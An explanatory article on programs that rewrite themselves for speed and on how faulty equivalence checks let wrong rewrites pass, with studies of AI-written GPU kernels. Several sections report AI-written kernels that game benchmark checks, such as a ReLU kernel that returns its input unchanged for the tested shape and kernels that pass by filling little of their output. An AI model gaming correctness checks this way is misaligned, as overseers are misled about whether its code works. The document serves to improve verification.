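# When a program rewrites itself for speed and the equivalence check is faulty: failure modes and lessons for safe self-modification

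## How a program optimises itself, and what the equivalence check is for

A self-optimising program replaces parts of its own code with faster versions. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, have rewritten code for speed for decades, and a compiler written in its own language can optimise its own code. In artificial intelligence, self-optimisation is part of the wider subject of self-improvement. It has recently begun to matter in practice because AI systems now write much of the code that trains and runs AI systems.

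Faster code is useful only if its output is still correct. A self-optimising program therefore needs an equivalence check, which is a test or proof that decides whether proposed code gives the same output as the code it would replace. The check is also software and can have bugs. If it does, the program ends up with the fastest code that passes the faulty check, and that code is often wrong.

### The loop

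The process starts with a reference version, the existing code whose output is treated as correct. The program, or an AI system working on it, proposes a candidate rewrite. The equivalence check compares the candidate's output with the reference version's. If the candidate passes, the program times it. If the candidate is also faster than the current code, it replaces that code, and the process repeats.

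In *My first superoptimizer*, Henley (2023) built a very small working superoptimiser, a program that searches for the best possible code with the same result as a given piece of code. It works on a language Henley invented with four instructions: load a number into the first memory cell, swap two cells, combine two cells by exclusive-or (a bit-by-bit comparison), and add one to a cell. The optimiser generates every program up to a set length, runs each one from a memory full of zeros, and keeps the shortest one whose final memory matches the target. Given a seven-instruction program that fills four cells with 3, it found a four-instruction program that loads 3 into the first cell and then combines that cell with each of the other three. Exclusive-or with zero leaves a number unchanged, so each zero becomes a 3.

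The short program depends on the memory starting as zeros. If the second cell starts with a 5, the original program still leaves a 3 there, because it overwrites whatever the cell held, whereas the short program leaves a 6. Henley's emulator always starts from zeros, so the two programs are equivalent within it, and Henley lists other start states as future work. But anyone who copied the short program into a setting where the memory was already in use would get wrong results, even though the code had passed its check.

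Trying every program is also too slow to be practical. Henley stopped one search for a six-cell target after it had tried 1.58 billion programs in over half an hour. Current systems have a language model propose the candidates instead, which lets the loop handle real software, but the check still serves the same purpose.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) expects the gains to shrink quickly when an optimiser works on its own source code, perhaps from 20% on the first pass to 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. This is reasonable as long as the output has to stay the same, because there is only so much time to save on a fixed job, but it no longer holds if the optimiser can save time by not doing the job.

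### Proper modifications

A change to an algorithm is a *proper modification* if the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input. Running forever counts as an output, so a rewrite that runs forever on an input where the original halted is not proper. A change is an *optimisation* if it shortens the average running time over typical inputs, and a *strict optimisation* if it shortens it on every input.

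A change can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a program starts storing its past answers and checks the store before calculating anything. Its outputs stay the same, so the modification is proper. The change saves time whenever an input recurs, so with enough repetition it is an optimisation. It is not a strict one, because the extra lookup slows down every new input. Deciding whether a change is proper is much harder than timing it, and no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether their outputs always match.

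These definitions were made for an argument that an AI with good goals, when rewriting itself to run faster, may make only proper modifications. The AI's decision in a given situation is an output of its code. If a rewrite for speed changes that decision, it has changed something other than speed, and nobody chose the new decision or had a reason for it. The argument allows one exception, for an AI that is still working out what people would want on reflection. Such an AI may change its answers, because the change comes from further reasoning.

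The rule usually applies only to the function being revised, because the program as a whole may need to behave differently. A chess program with a fixed time per move, for example, ought to play different moves once its search runs faster, since better moves were the reason for speeding it up. The routine that scores a position must still return the same score for the same position, but the program can score more positions and pick another move.

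This answer works for chess, but if every function keeps its output and the whole system still behaves differently, checking the functions cannot show that the system's behaviour is still acceptable. Yampolskiy describes a related difficulty. For an algorithm with one task, improvement is easy to measure as long as each generation is functionally equivalent to the last. General-purpose intelligent software may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to tell whether the new version is an improvement.

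### Two optimisation problems

The developer wants the fastest candidate that behaves the same as the reference version, but the optimisation loop looks for the fastest candidate that passes the equivalence check.

```
Intended optimisation:   minimise T(p)   subject to   p(x) = r(x) for every input x
Executed optimisation:   minimise T(p)   subject to   C(p, r) = accept
```

The second formula does not include the output, so equal output affects the search only through C. C can go wrong by passing a candidate that is not equivalent to the reference version (a *false acceptance*) or by rejecting one that is (a *false rejection*).

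If C makes neither error, both problems allow the same programs and have the same solution. If C makes only false rejections, fewer programs are allowed, but all of them are equivalent to the reference version, so the loop returns correct code that may be slower than the best available.

False acceptances put wrong programs into the set. A wrong program there does no harm if some correct program is faster, since the search will choose the faster one, but a program that skips the computation needed for the right answer usually saves time. So the executed optimisation is sure to return equivalent code only if the check never accepts a wrong program.

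If the equivalence check wrongly accepts incorrect programs, the best running time among the accepted programs can't get worse and may get much better. Someone looking at a chart of running times could therefore mistake a bug in the check for progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that has the form of the second formula. The company gives each new version of its AI model, Claude, some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible and still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Data Science Dojo gives a figure of 69.61 for the later Claude Mythos 5 on what appears to be the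 same task. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and that it is not a speedup of real training runs. The multiple is also meaningful only if the checks would have caught a version that trained the model wrongly.

### A sorting routine that stops sorting

A program that sorts lists might use insertion sort as its reference version. This simple, slow method takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The programmer wants the check to run the reference version and the candidate on copies of the same list and compare the results, but types the wrong name in one line.

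```
check(candidate, reference):
    for each list in test_lists:
        expected = copy(list);   reference(expected)    # sorts the copy in place
        actual   = copy(list);   candidate(actual)
        if actual ≠ actual:                             # should be: actual ≠ expected
            return REJECT
    return ACCEPT
```

The check compares the candidate's output with itself, so it accepts any candidate that finishes without crashing. More test lists would not help, because the check would still compare each output with itself.

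Here is how four versions perform on a list of 1,000 items in random order. The number of comparisons between items is a rough measure of running time.

| Version | Comparisons | Sorts the list? | Correct check | Faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort (reference) | about 250,000 | yes | accept | accept |
| Merge sort | about 8,700 | yes | accept | accept |
| One pass that swaps neighbours | 999 | no | reject | accept |
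| Empty function | 0 | no | reject | accept |

With the correct check, the loop settles on merge sort, which does the same job with about a twenty-ninth of the comparisons. The loop may well find merge sort with the faulty check too, but it then goes on to faster programs that don't sort correctly. A single pass that swaps neighbouring items when they are in the wrong order is faster than merge sort but leaves most lists unsorted. The empty function just returns the list unchanged. No program is faster, so a search that runs long enough ends there.

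The search solved the problem it was given. With the faulty check in the second formula, that problem was to find the fastest program that does not crash, and the correct solution is the empty function. The proposing system could find it just by trying short programs, without any knowledge of the bug or intent to exploit it.

Suppose the check had the opposite fault and wrongly rejected merge sort. The program would keep insertion sort and still sort every list correctly, but it would run somewhat slower than it could, and the effort spent on the search would be wasted. Once someone repaired the check, the search could propose merge sort again and it could pass.

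The empty function also harms other parts of the program that rely on sorted lists. A binary search, for instance, finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list. On an unsorted one, it will miss items that are there and give no error message. The damage can also remain after the check is repaired. If the loop uses its newest accepted code as the reference version for the next round, the reference is now a function that leaves the list alone, and the repaired check would reject every candidate that sorts.

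For this reason, a designer who has to choose will normally prefer a check that rejects too much. But a check that rejects everything is useless, even though it never accepts a faulty rewrite. In some programs, speed is also part of correctness. For example, a controller that calculates the correct braking force too late has failed. Developers competing with others may also find that a strict check slows them down, and feel pressure to loosen it. The purpose of the check is still to ensure that the rewritten program produces the same output, because the extra speed isn't worth having otherwise.

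### Where such loops run now

Developers now apply the loop to GPU kernels (small programs that each carry out one neural-network operation on a graphics processor), to compilers, and to the code that trains AI models. Business Standard described several such systems in June 2026. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for new algorithms for uses such as chip design and data centre scheduling, while people define the problems and decide how to evaluate the results. Darwin Gödel Machines, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, are coding agents that alter their own code. They are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said self-improvement suits code, mathematics and games because a system's proposals can be validated in those fields.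 Business Standard explained that software "either runs or it does not", but that test is too weak, because the empty sorting routine runs without sorting anything.

The leading laboratories now leave most of their coding to AI. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and each engineer's daily volume of code was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes. The company's earlier figure, more than 80% in May, counted lines merged into production, so the two are not directly comparable. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported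 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. The available figures for OpenAI measure work done by agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts it at 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded only 25% of the time on code for running and serving models, where speed matters a lot.

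People still supervise this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, and that it worked with full autonomy in none of the areas Anthropic measured. But there is now more code than people can comfortably read, and Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In Anthropic's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

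## Deciding what "the same output" has to mean

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether one is a proper modification of the other, and for much practical code, developers would not want to require identical output. Anyone building an equivalence check therefore has to choose a specification, an exact statement of what must stay the same. Even a bug-free check will accept harmful rewrites if the specification allows them.

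### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, they could write two small programs and use the checker to compare them.

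```
A(x):   run M on w and discard the result;   return 0
B(x):   return 0
```

Given a program M and an input w, program A returns 0 if M halts on w and otherwise runs forever. Program B always returns 0. The two are equivalent exactly when M halts on w, so a perfect equivalence checker cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem.

An optimiser might well propose rewriting A as B, since B removes a calculation whose result nobody uses. The change is correct only if that calculation would have finished.

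The problem is undecidable even when every program is compared with one fixed program, since B is the same in every case above. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives a similar proof with another fixed, trivial program. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* shows that even a checker that may run forever on some pairs cannot eventually confirm all equivalent pairs, nor can it eventually confirm all non-equivalent pairs. If one program has answered and the other is still running, the checker has no general way to determine whether the second will finish.

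### Getting by without a perfect checker

An optimiser doesn't need a perfect checker. Its checker can accept a rewrite only after finding a proof of equivalence, and reject everything else, including rewrites for which it runs out of time. If the proofs are correct, there are no false acceptances. There must be infinitely many false rejections, because if there were finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and make the checker perfect, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't determine how much speed is lost to those rejections. A time limit may rule out the most inventive rewrites, but most useful programs have far more structure than the worst cases in the theorem, which may make equivalence easier to prove.

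An optimiser can also avoid comparing two finished programs, because producing an equivalent program is easier than recognising one. For example, you can add a fragment that does nothing to the start of a program without changing its output, and you don't need to analyse the rest of the program to know this. Compilers apply many small changes that each preserve output, and verified compilers come with a proof that the whole translation preserves it too.

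This only works if every rewrite rule is correct, and some rules of ordinary algebra fail on a computer. In standard binary arithmetic, replacing x/2 with x × 0.5 is safe, but replacing x/10 with x × 0.1 can change the result because binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly. For example, 3/10 gives 0.3, while 3 × 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004.

The rules also limit which programs the optimiser can reach. An AI might write code that no engineer would arrive at by small steps, much as an evolutionary search once produced a strange but working circuit for telling high frequencies from low ones. A competent AI that plans each change may avoid code it cannot verify, but in many current loops a language model writes a whole new candidate and relies on the check to catch errors, so the check must still compare two finished programs.

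Another reply to the theorem is that real inputs are finite, so a check could in principle try them all. The table shows how long that would take at a billion tests per second.

| Input to the function | Number of possible inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
| One 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

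A million machines, each running a trillion tests per second, would need nearly 800 times the present age of the universe to test every pair of 64-bit numbers. But exhaustive testing is practical for very small inputs. Some neural-network formats use 16 bits per number, so a check can cover every pair of such numbers in a few seconds, though it cannot cover every matrix with thousands of entries.

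Finite memory makes the halting problem solvable in principle too, because a deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. But a machine with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

### Identical bits

The strictest specification requires the candidate to return the same bits as the reference version. This works well for sorting, file compression and most whole-number calculations, where the optimiser can still move data more efficiently or skip repeated work. But it rules out many of the most useful rewrites for calculations with fractions, because the order of addition affects the result.

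Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from an AI company, illustrates the problem with three numbers:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20  =  0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20)  =  0.1
```

The format has room for about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 10^20 changes nothing. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The company also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

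Graphics processors are fast because they split work among many cores. To add 100 numbers, five cores might each add 20 and then combine their totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the result rarely matches a one-by-one sum bit for bit. A bitwise check would reject the faster sum even if it were more accurate.

The reference version may itself give different outputs for the same input. Services that run language models process users' requests in batches, and many kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The output for one person's request can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random word choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words).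 Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, such kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) lets a kernel match the reference version approximately, but requires its output for an unchanged input to stay bitwise identical when the rest of the batch changes. Of 83 published AI-written kernels to which the bitwise requirement applied, 19 broke it. The researchers then added the requirement to three AI systems that write kernels, and fed each failure back to the system as a hint. The share of kernels that met it rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup. So a developer can get some bitwise guarantees with little loss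 of speed by requiring them only where they matter.

### Equality within a tolerance

Most checks on numerical code accept small differences. A common rule compares each element *a* of the candidate's output with the corresponding element *b* of the reference output:

```
|a − b|  ≤  atol + rtol × |b|
```

The allowed error is the absolute tolerance, atol, plus the relative tolerance, rtol, multiplied by the size of the correct value. If both tolerances are 0.01, a correct value of 100 allows an error of 1.01, while a correct value of 0.001 allows an error of just over 0.01, about ten times the value. A kernel whose correct outputs are all about that small could pass by returning only zeros. *ForgeKernel* (2026) avoids this for some kernels with small outputs by scaling the tolerance and checking that the two outputs, taken as vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

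A tolerance can also permit a real loss of quality. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) compares two kernels for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to each other. Both pass the rule above at every input length tested, with both tolerances set to 0.01, but the faster one is measurably less precise, especially in one of the values used for training. The check worked correctly, because whoever set the tolerance accepted that much loss in advance. A search that rewards only speed provides no incentive to keep more precision than the tolerance requires.

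Whether a small difference in output is harmless depends on how the output is used. In one training experiment by Thinking Machines, the software that generated a model's answers and the software that trained the model on them did arithmetic slightly differently, and the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly once the two produced bit-for-bit identical results, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

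Later steps can hide an error as well as magnify it. For example, if the next operation turns every negative number into zero, an error among the negative numbers won't show in the final output. *MKEvolve* (2026) therefore argues for checking the parts of a complex kernel separately. It also finds that errors grow with matrix size and differ between operations, so no single tolerance suits them all.

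Low-precision arithmetic makes the choice harder still, because even correct kernels produce a few large errors. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels, therefore requires only a certain share of the output elements, such as 95%, to be within a tight tolerance. This is reasonable if the large errors are scattered at random, but the rule doesn't limit how wrong the remaining elements can be, so a kernel that never calculated the last 4% of its output could also pass.

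Some failures would remain however wide the tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) found that, of 2,638 kernels another system had accepted, 39.5% failed checks that involve no tolerance.

### Only the properties that callers rely on

Instead of comparing outputs, a developer can list the properties that other code needs. For a sorting routine, the result must be in order and must contain the same items as the input. This specification allows equal items to appear in any sequence. Insertion sort keeps them in their original sequence, while some faster methods do not. The difference doesn't matter for a list of plain numbers, but it does for a program that sorts emails by date and then by sender, and relies on each sender's messages staying in date order. Replacing insertion sort with one of those faster methods would break that program, even though the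 new routine meets its specification.

It is also easy to omit a property that seems too obvious to write down. If the specification only requires the result to be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is in order.

*Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF* (2026) checks a faster kernel for labelling long sequences, such as genomes, by testing properties of its output. The kernel adds numbers in a different order from its reference version, so its authors did not expect the outputs to match bit for bit. They checked that every probability was between 0 and 1, that the probabilities at each position added up to 1, that the total over all positions was right, and that padding positions got zero probability. In the largest test, which had 24 possible labels, a kernel that ignored the data and gave every label a probability of 1/24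 at every real position would meet all four conditions. They also compared the kernel's gradients (how the result responds to small changes in the input values) with separate numerical estimates, a test that a kernel that ignored the data would be very unlikely to pass.

### Equal probabilities for random programs

A program that makes random choices can give different outputs on each run and still be correct. What has to stay the same is the probability of each output. *FlashInfer-Bench* runs a random kernel many times and compares how often each output appears, *f*, with how often it should appear, *q*, using the total variation distance:

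```
TVD(f, q)  =  ½ × Σ |f_i − q_i|
```

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. A check based on it accepts any sampling method that gets the frequencies nearly right. With a threshold of 0.01, however, an output that should appear once in a million runs could appear almost once in a hundred. If that output is dangerous, the sampler is unsafe even if it is accurate on average. The benchmark partly addresses this by rejecting any kernel that even once selects an option the settings exclude.

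The number of samples also limits what a check can detect. *FlashSampling* (2026) tested a faster sampler with 128,000 possible outputs by drawing 10 million samples, and a standard statistical test found no significant difference from the reference version. This is good evidence against a large error, but the samples average only 78 per output, and rare outputs would get far fewer.

Frequencies also don't show the order of the results. A simulated coin that alternates between heads and tails has exactly the right frequencies, but anyone can predict the next toss.

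### What a comparison of outputs leaves out

Some specifications require the right output only if the program finishes. A candidate that runs forever meets such a specification, since it never gives a wrong answer. The definition of a proper modification avoids this by counting failure to finish as an output. A test can't detect that output, though, because it must end at some point, and a program still running then may just be slow.

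Errors also need their own rule. If the reference version stops with an error message when a file is missing, a candidate that carries on with an empty file may do more damage than one that crashes. Numerical code often marks an undefined result as NaN ("not a number"), and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A check that rejects a candidate when its error is greater than the tolerance will therefore accept NaN. *FlashInfer-Bench* explicitly rejects NaN when it compares outputs element by element.

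A rewrite that is faster on average can still be slower on some inputs or use more memory. Merge sort is faster than insertion sort on random lists, but on a list of 1,000 items that is already sorted, it needs about 5,000 comparisons while insertion sort needs only 999. Merge sort also usually needs extra memory for a second copy of the list. A specification that requires only sorted output allows merge sort to replace insertion sort even in programs the change would make worse, such as those that mostly receive sorted lists or run on very small devices.

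A rewrite can also leak information. Suppose an employee asks a company's email server for a list of messages, and the specification allows any order. The server could choose the order according to what is in the boss's inbox. Every order is correct, so a check of the output will accept this. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a single request can reveal more than 21 bits of secret information. An optimiser could introduce such a leak by accident, because returning messages in the order they are stored is a natural way to save time, and that order may depend on other people's mail.

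Fixing the order does not close every leak. The server may return the same list but take longer when the boss has more mail. Even if the total time is the same, the server may write to memory at different moments, which another program on the same machine might be able to detect. Storing past answers is normally a proper modification, but it creates a timing leak if users share the store, because a user who gets a fast reply can infer that someone has already asked the same question.

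To rule out such leaks, a specification has to compare two runs of the same program. If only the secret information differs between the runs, the employee must see the same thing in both, including the timing. The specification can still leave the optimiser some freedom, which compilers need in order to choose among many correct translations of a program. The developer defines a set of acceptable behaviours, each of which always responds in the same way to the same permitted information, and the optimiser chooses one without using any secrets. But the developer still has to think of each kind of leak beforehand. For example, a specification that covers total running time does not cover the timing of writes to memory.

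### Components and the whole system

Suppose the chess program has a fixed time per move and there are about 30 possible moves in each position. Looking one move further ahead then takes about 30 times as much work. Five rewrites that each double the speed make the search 32 times as fast, which is enough to look one move further ahead in the same time. Five exactly equivalent rewrites can therefore change how the program plays.

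People who discussed the rule that an AI may make only proper modifications disagreed about how much this matters. Critics of the rule pointed out that people speed up a program to get different and better results from the whole system. Many methods also improve an approximate answer step by step, and a faster version could either stop at the same rough answer or continue to a better one. On this view, component equivalence solves at most half of the problem, because each improvement also changes the inputs the components receive.

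The reply was that the two levels need different rules. Suppose an AI calculates the paths of projectiles and also works out what people would want on reflection. If it calculates the paths faster, it has more time to work out what people would want and may reach a different answer, which is welcome. But the calculated paths must stay the same, or the projectiles will miss.

This reply sets the right requirement for the component but provides no check on the whole system. The critics' point about inputs also weakens the evidence that the component is equivalent. A deeper chess search reaches positions that the old search never did and passes them to the scoring routine. If a developer tested the new scoring routine only on positions from old games, those tests don't show whether it matches the old routine on the new ones.

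Developers can separate a change in speed from a change in behaviour by limiting work instead of time. If the chess program examines a fixed number of positions per move, a faster version should choose the same move sooner, and a check can compare the moves directly. The developer can then decide separately whether to raise the limit, judging the new behaviour on its merits. This is harder in a large system, where a faster component may change which message arrives first or whether another component times out. Limiting work also postpones the benefit the developer wanted.

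Even if the whole system is equivalent to the old one, it keeps the old one's flaws. The check will accept a rewrite that reproduces a bug and reject one that fixes it. Likewise, if an AI system pursues a harmful goal, a perfect equivalence check will ensure that each faster version pursues it too.

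## Testing outputs, and what a passed test shows

Most developers check an AI-written GPU kernel by running it and comparing its output with the reference version's. They follow the example of KernelBench, a widely used collection of 250 kernel-writing problems. Its check generates five random inputs and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance on all five. The inputs differ only in their values, with the same shape (the number of rows and columns, for instance) and number format each time. Many of the problems use only values between 0 and 1.

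*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also use such verdicts as rewards when they train models to write kernels. A model trained this way learns to write whatever passes the check.

### The bound from n passed tests

Suppose a kernel gives wrong answers on a fraction p of the inputs that the test generator can produce. If the tests are independent, the chance that the kernel passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. A developer who has seen n passes can ask how large p could be before that result becomes surprising. Setting the limit at a 5% chance gives

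```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05
        p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/n)     (about 3/n when n is large)
```

This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Tests passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Five passes are therefore weak evidence. A kernel that fails on 45% of inputs passes five tests about one time in twenty. Even 3,000 passes don't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong outputs a day in a kernel that runs a million times a day.

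An accepted kernel doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how many bad kernels developers submit. If all 1,000 submitted kernels each fail on 45% of inputs, the five-input check will accept about 50 of them, and every accepted kernel will be bad.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. In practice, this restriction matters more than the number of tests.

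### More tests of the same kind

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. KernelBench tests it on values between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged whenever the input has the shape used in the test. The kernel scored a 374-fold speedup. It would pass three million tests of this kind, and the bound would correctly put its failure rate on such inputs below one in a million. But it is wrong on every input of that shape that contains a negative number.

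The mismatch between test inputs and real ones can be much harder to spot. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel that should add up a column of numbers and then apply GELU, a function that is almost zero for numbers well below zero. The kernel stops adding one step too early and leaves out half the column. With the benchmark's inputs, the full sum and the half sum are both so far below zero that GELU gives nearly the same result for both. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, within the tolerance of 0.01. Inputs that made the sums larger would expose the error.

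Biberstein and colleagues examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed random testing. Their method considers all possible inputs for one position in the output. They confirmed errors in 600 kernels, or 8.6%. The true share may be higher, because 3,047 kernels either timed out during the check or used features the method didn't support.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelMutate* that adding more tests of the same kind helps little. They rejected 177 of 838 published kernels using five random inputs, and 179 using 32. When they instead used 32 inputs with boundary values, such as zeros and very large numbers, they rejected 309.

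The five-input check had accepted 548 of the 838 kernels. Of those, 136 (24.8%) failed some other test in their original number format. One of them calculates ReLU correctly but also overwrites the negative numbers in its input, so any later code that reads the input gets the wrong data. Another 362 failed only in other number formats, nearly always because they would not run on 16-bit inputs. Their developers may never have promised 16-bit support, so those failures limit where the kernels can be used as replacements but don't show that their answers are wrong.

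Zhang and colleagues tested kernels from seven language models on four versions of each input: the original values, those values multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. They kept the input's shape fixed because writing a kernel for one shape is often a legitimate way to make it faster. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model had written a kernel that passed on the original values and failed on another version. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times under the full new evaluation, but most of that drop came from timing the kernels against a faster setting of the standard library.

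Reversing the signs exposed the most failures, including the ReLU kernel's. Multiplying the inputs by 3 exposed a rounding problem in a kernel that calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. The formula is algebraically correct, but when the two quantities are large and nearly equal, rounding errors can be large compared with their difference. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 on the larger ones.

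Some wrong kernels passed all four versions. One averages a table of 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns after multiplying each entry by its row's label instead of its column's label. The entries and labels are random and unrelated, so the wrong average is almost equal to the correct one, and scaling the values or reversing their signs doesn't change that. An input whose entries were related to the column labels would reveal the mistake.

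### Shapes that the test never tries

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested whether varied shapes would expose errors that a fixed shape hides. Of the 24 kernels tested, 15 were correct and nine contained errors that language models are known to make, such as a missing square root. All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed shape. Sarkar then ran each kernel on 30 random cases in each of two number formats, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 7, and compared the results with a 64-bit reference. This check rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. It also classified every kernel correctly in an extended set of 26, run on five types of graphics processor.

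One of the errors appears only with some input shapes. Softmax turns a row of numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each number and dividing by the total. The kernel reads each row in blocks and has to fill any unused places in a block. It should fill them with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the faulty kernel uses 0, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block with four places, it returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers in a block of 256 places leaves nothing to fill, so the error disappears.

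Tests still need ordinary sizes as well as small ones. A companion study, Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), compared seven ways of choosing inputs. Sizes of 128, 256 and 512 exposed the errors in 64% of runs of faulty kernels, but never the two softmax errors. Sizes of 1, 3 and 7 raised that rate to 78% without rejecting any correct kernel. But for an error in an attention kernel, the small sizes exposed it in only 25% of runs, while a mixture of sizes exposed it in 50%.

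Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels, so these results don't show how often real models make such errors. The errors may also be fairly easy to catch. When Li and colleagues adapted ten of them for eleven testing methods, every method, including one that used only five random inputs, caught all ten.

### When zeros pass

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) examined 60 KernelBench problems to see whether a kernel could pass by returning only zeros. It could on four problems with the tolerance for 16-bit numbers, and on two with the stricter tolerance for 32-bit numbers.

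One of the four is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of probabilities adds up to 1, so the average correct value is about 0.0000025, far below the test's tolerance of 0.01. Two AI-written kernels passed this test with wrong answers. The first applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a 1.741x speedup, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues regarded it as their best result. The second scored a 283x speedup but had filled in only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it because no kernel could move the required data that fast.

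A relative error removes the dependence on size. Agarwal and colleagues treat the outputs as vectors and divide the length of their difference by the length of the correct output:

```
‖candidate − reference‖ / ‖reference‖  <  0.02
```

An output of all zeros has a relative error of 1, however small the right answers are. They also check known properties of the result. Both softmax kernels would have failed a check that each row adds up to 1.

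Returning zeros is sometimes correct. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose answer is zero for every input. One replaces all positive numbers with zero, then all negative ones. GPT-5.5 detected the constant outputs and wrote kernels that return zeros immediately, for speedups of up to 235 times. These kernels are equivalent to their reference versions, so an equivalence check should accept them. Zhang and colleagues removed the problems because they don't measure a model's skill at writing kernels.

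### The cost of a tighter tolerance

A tighter tolerance catches more errors but also rejects more correct kernels. Sarkar (2026) measured both effects in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, found the level that 95% of the runs stayed below, and multiplied it by 1.5 to set the tolerance. These tolerances were usually far tighter than the hand-picked ones, in one case by a factor of 2,184.

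| | Hand-picked tolerances | Measured tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of faulty kernels that failed | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
| Runs of correct kernels that failed | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

The new tolerances caught 229 more faulty runs and wrongly failed 20 correct ones. This is probably worthwhile for a program that rewrites itself, since a false rejection only means missing a speedup. But a check that runs a kernel many times and rejects it after any failure will reject correct kernels more often. If every correct run had a 1.1% chance of failing, a correct kernel would fail at least one of 100 runs about two times in three. Sarkar's false rejections were concentrated in a few operations, so those operations could become very hard to improve. Sarkar also set and tested the tolerances on the same collection of runs, so new runs might produce more false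 rejections.

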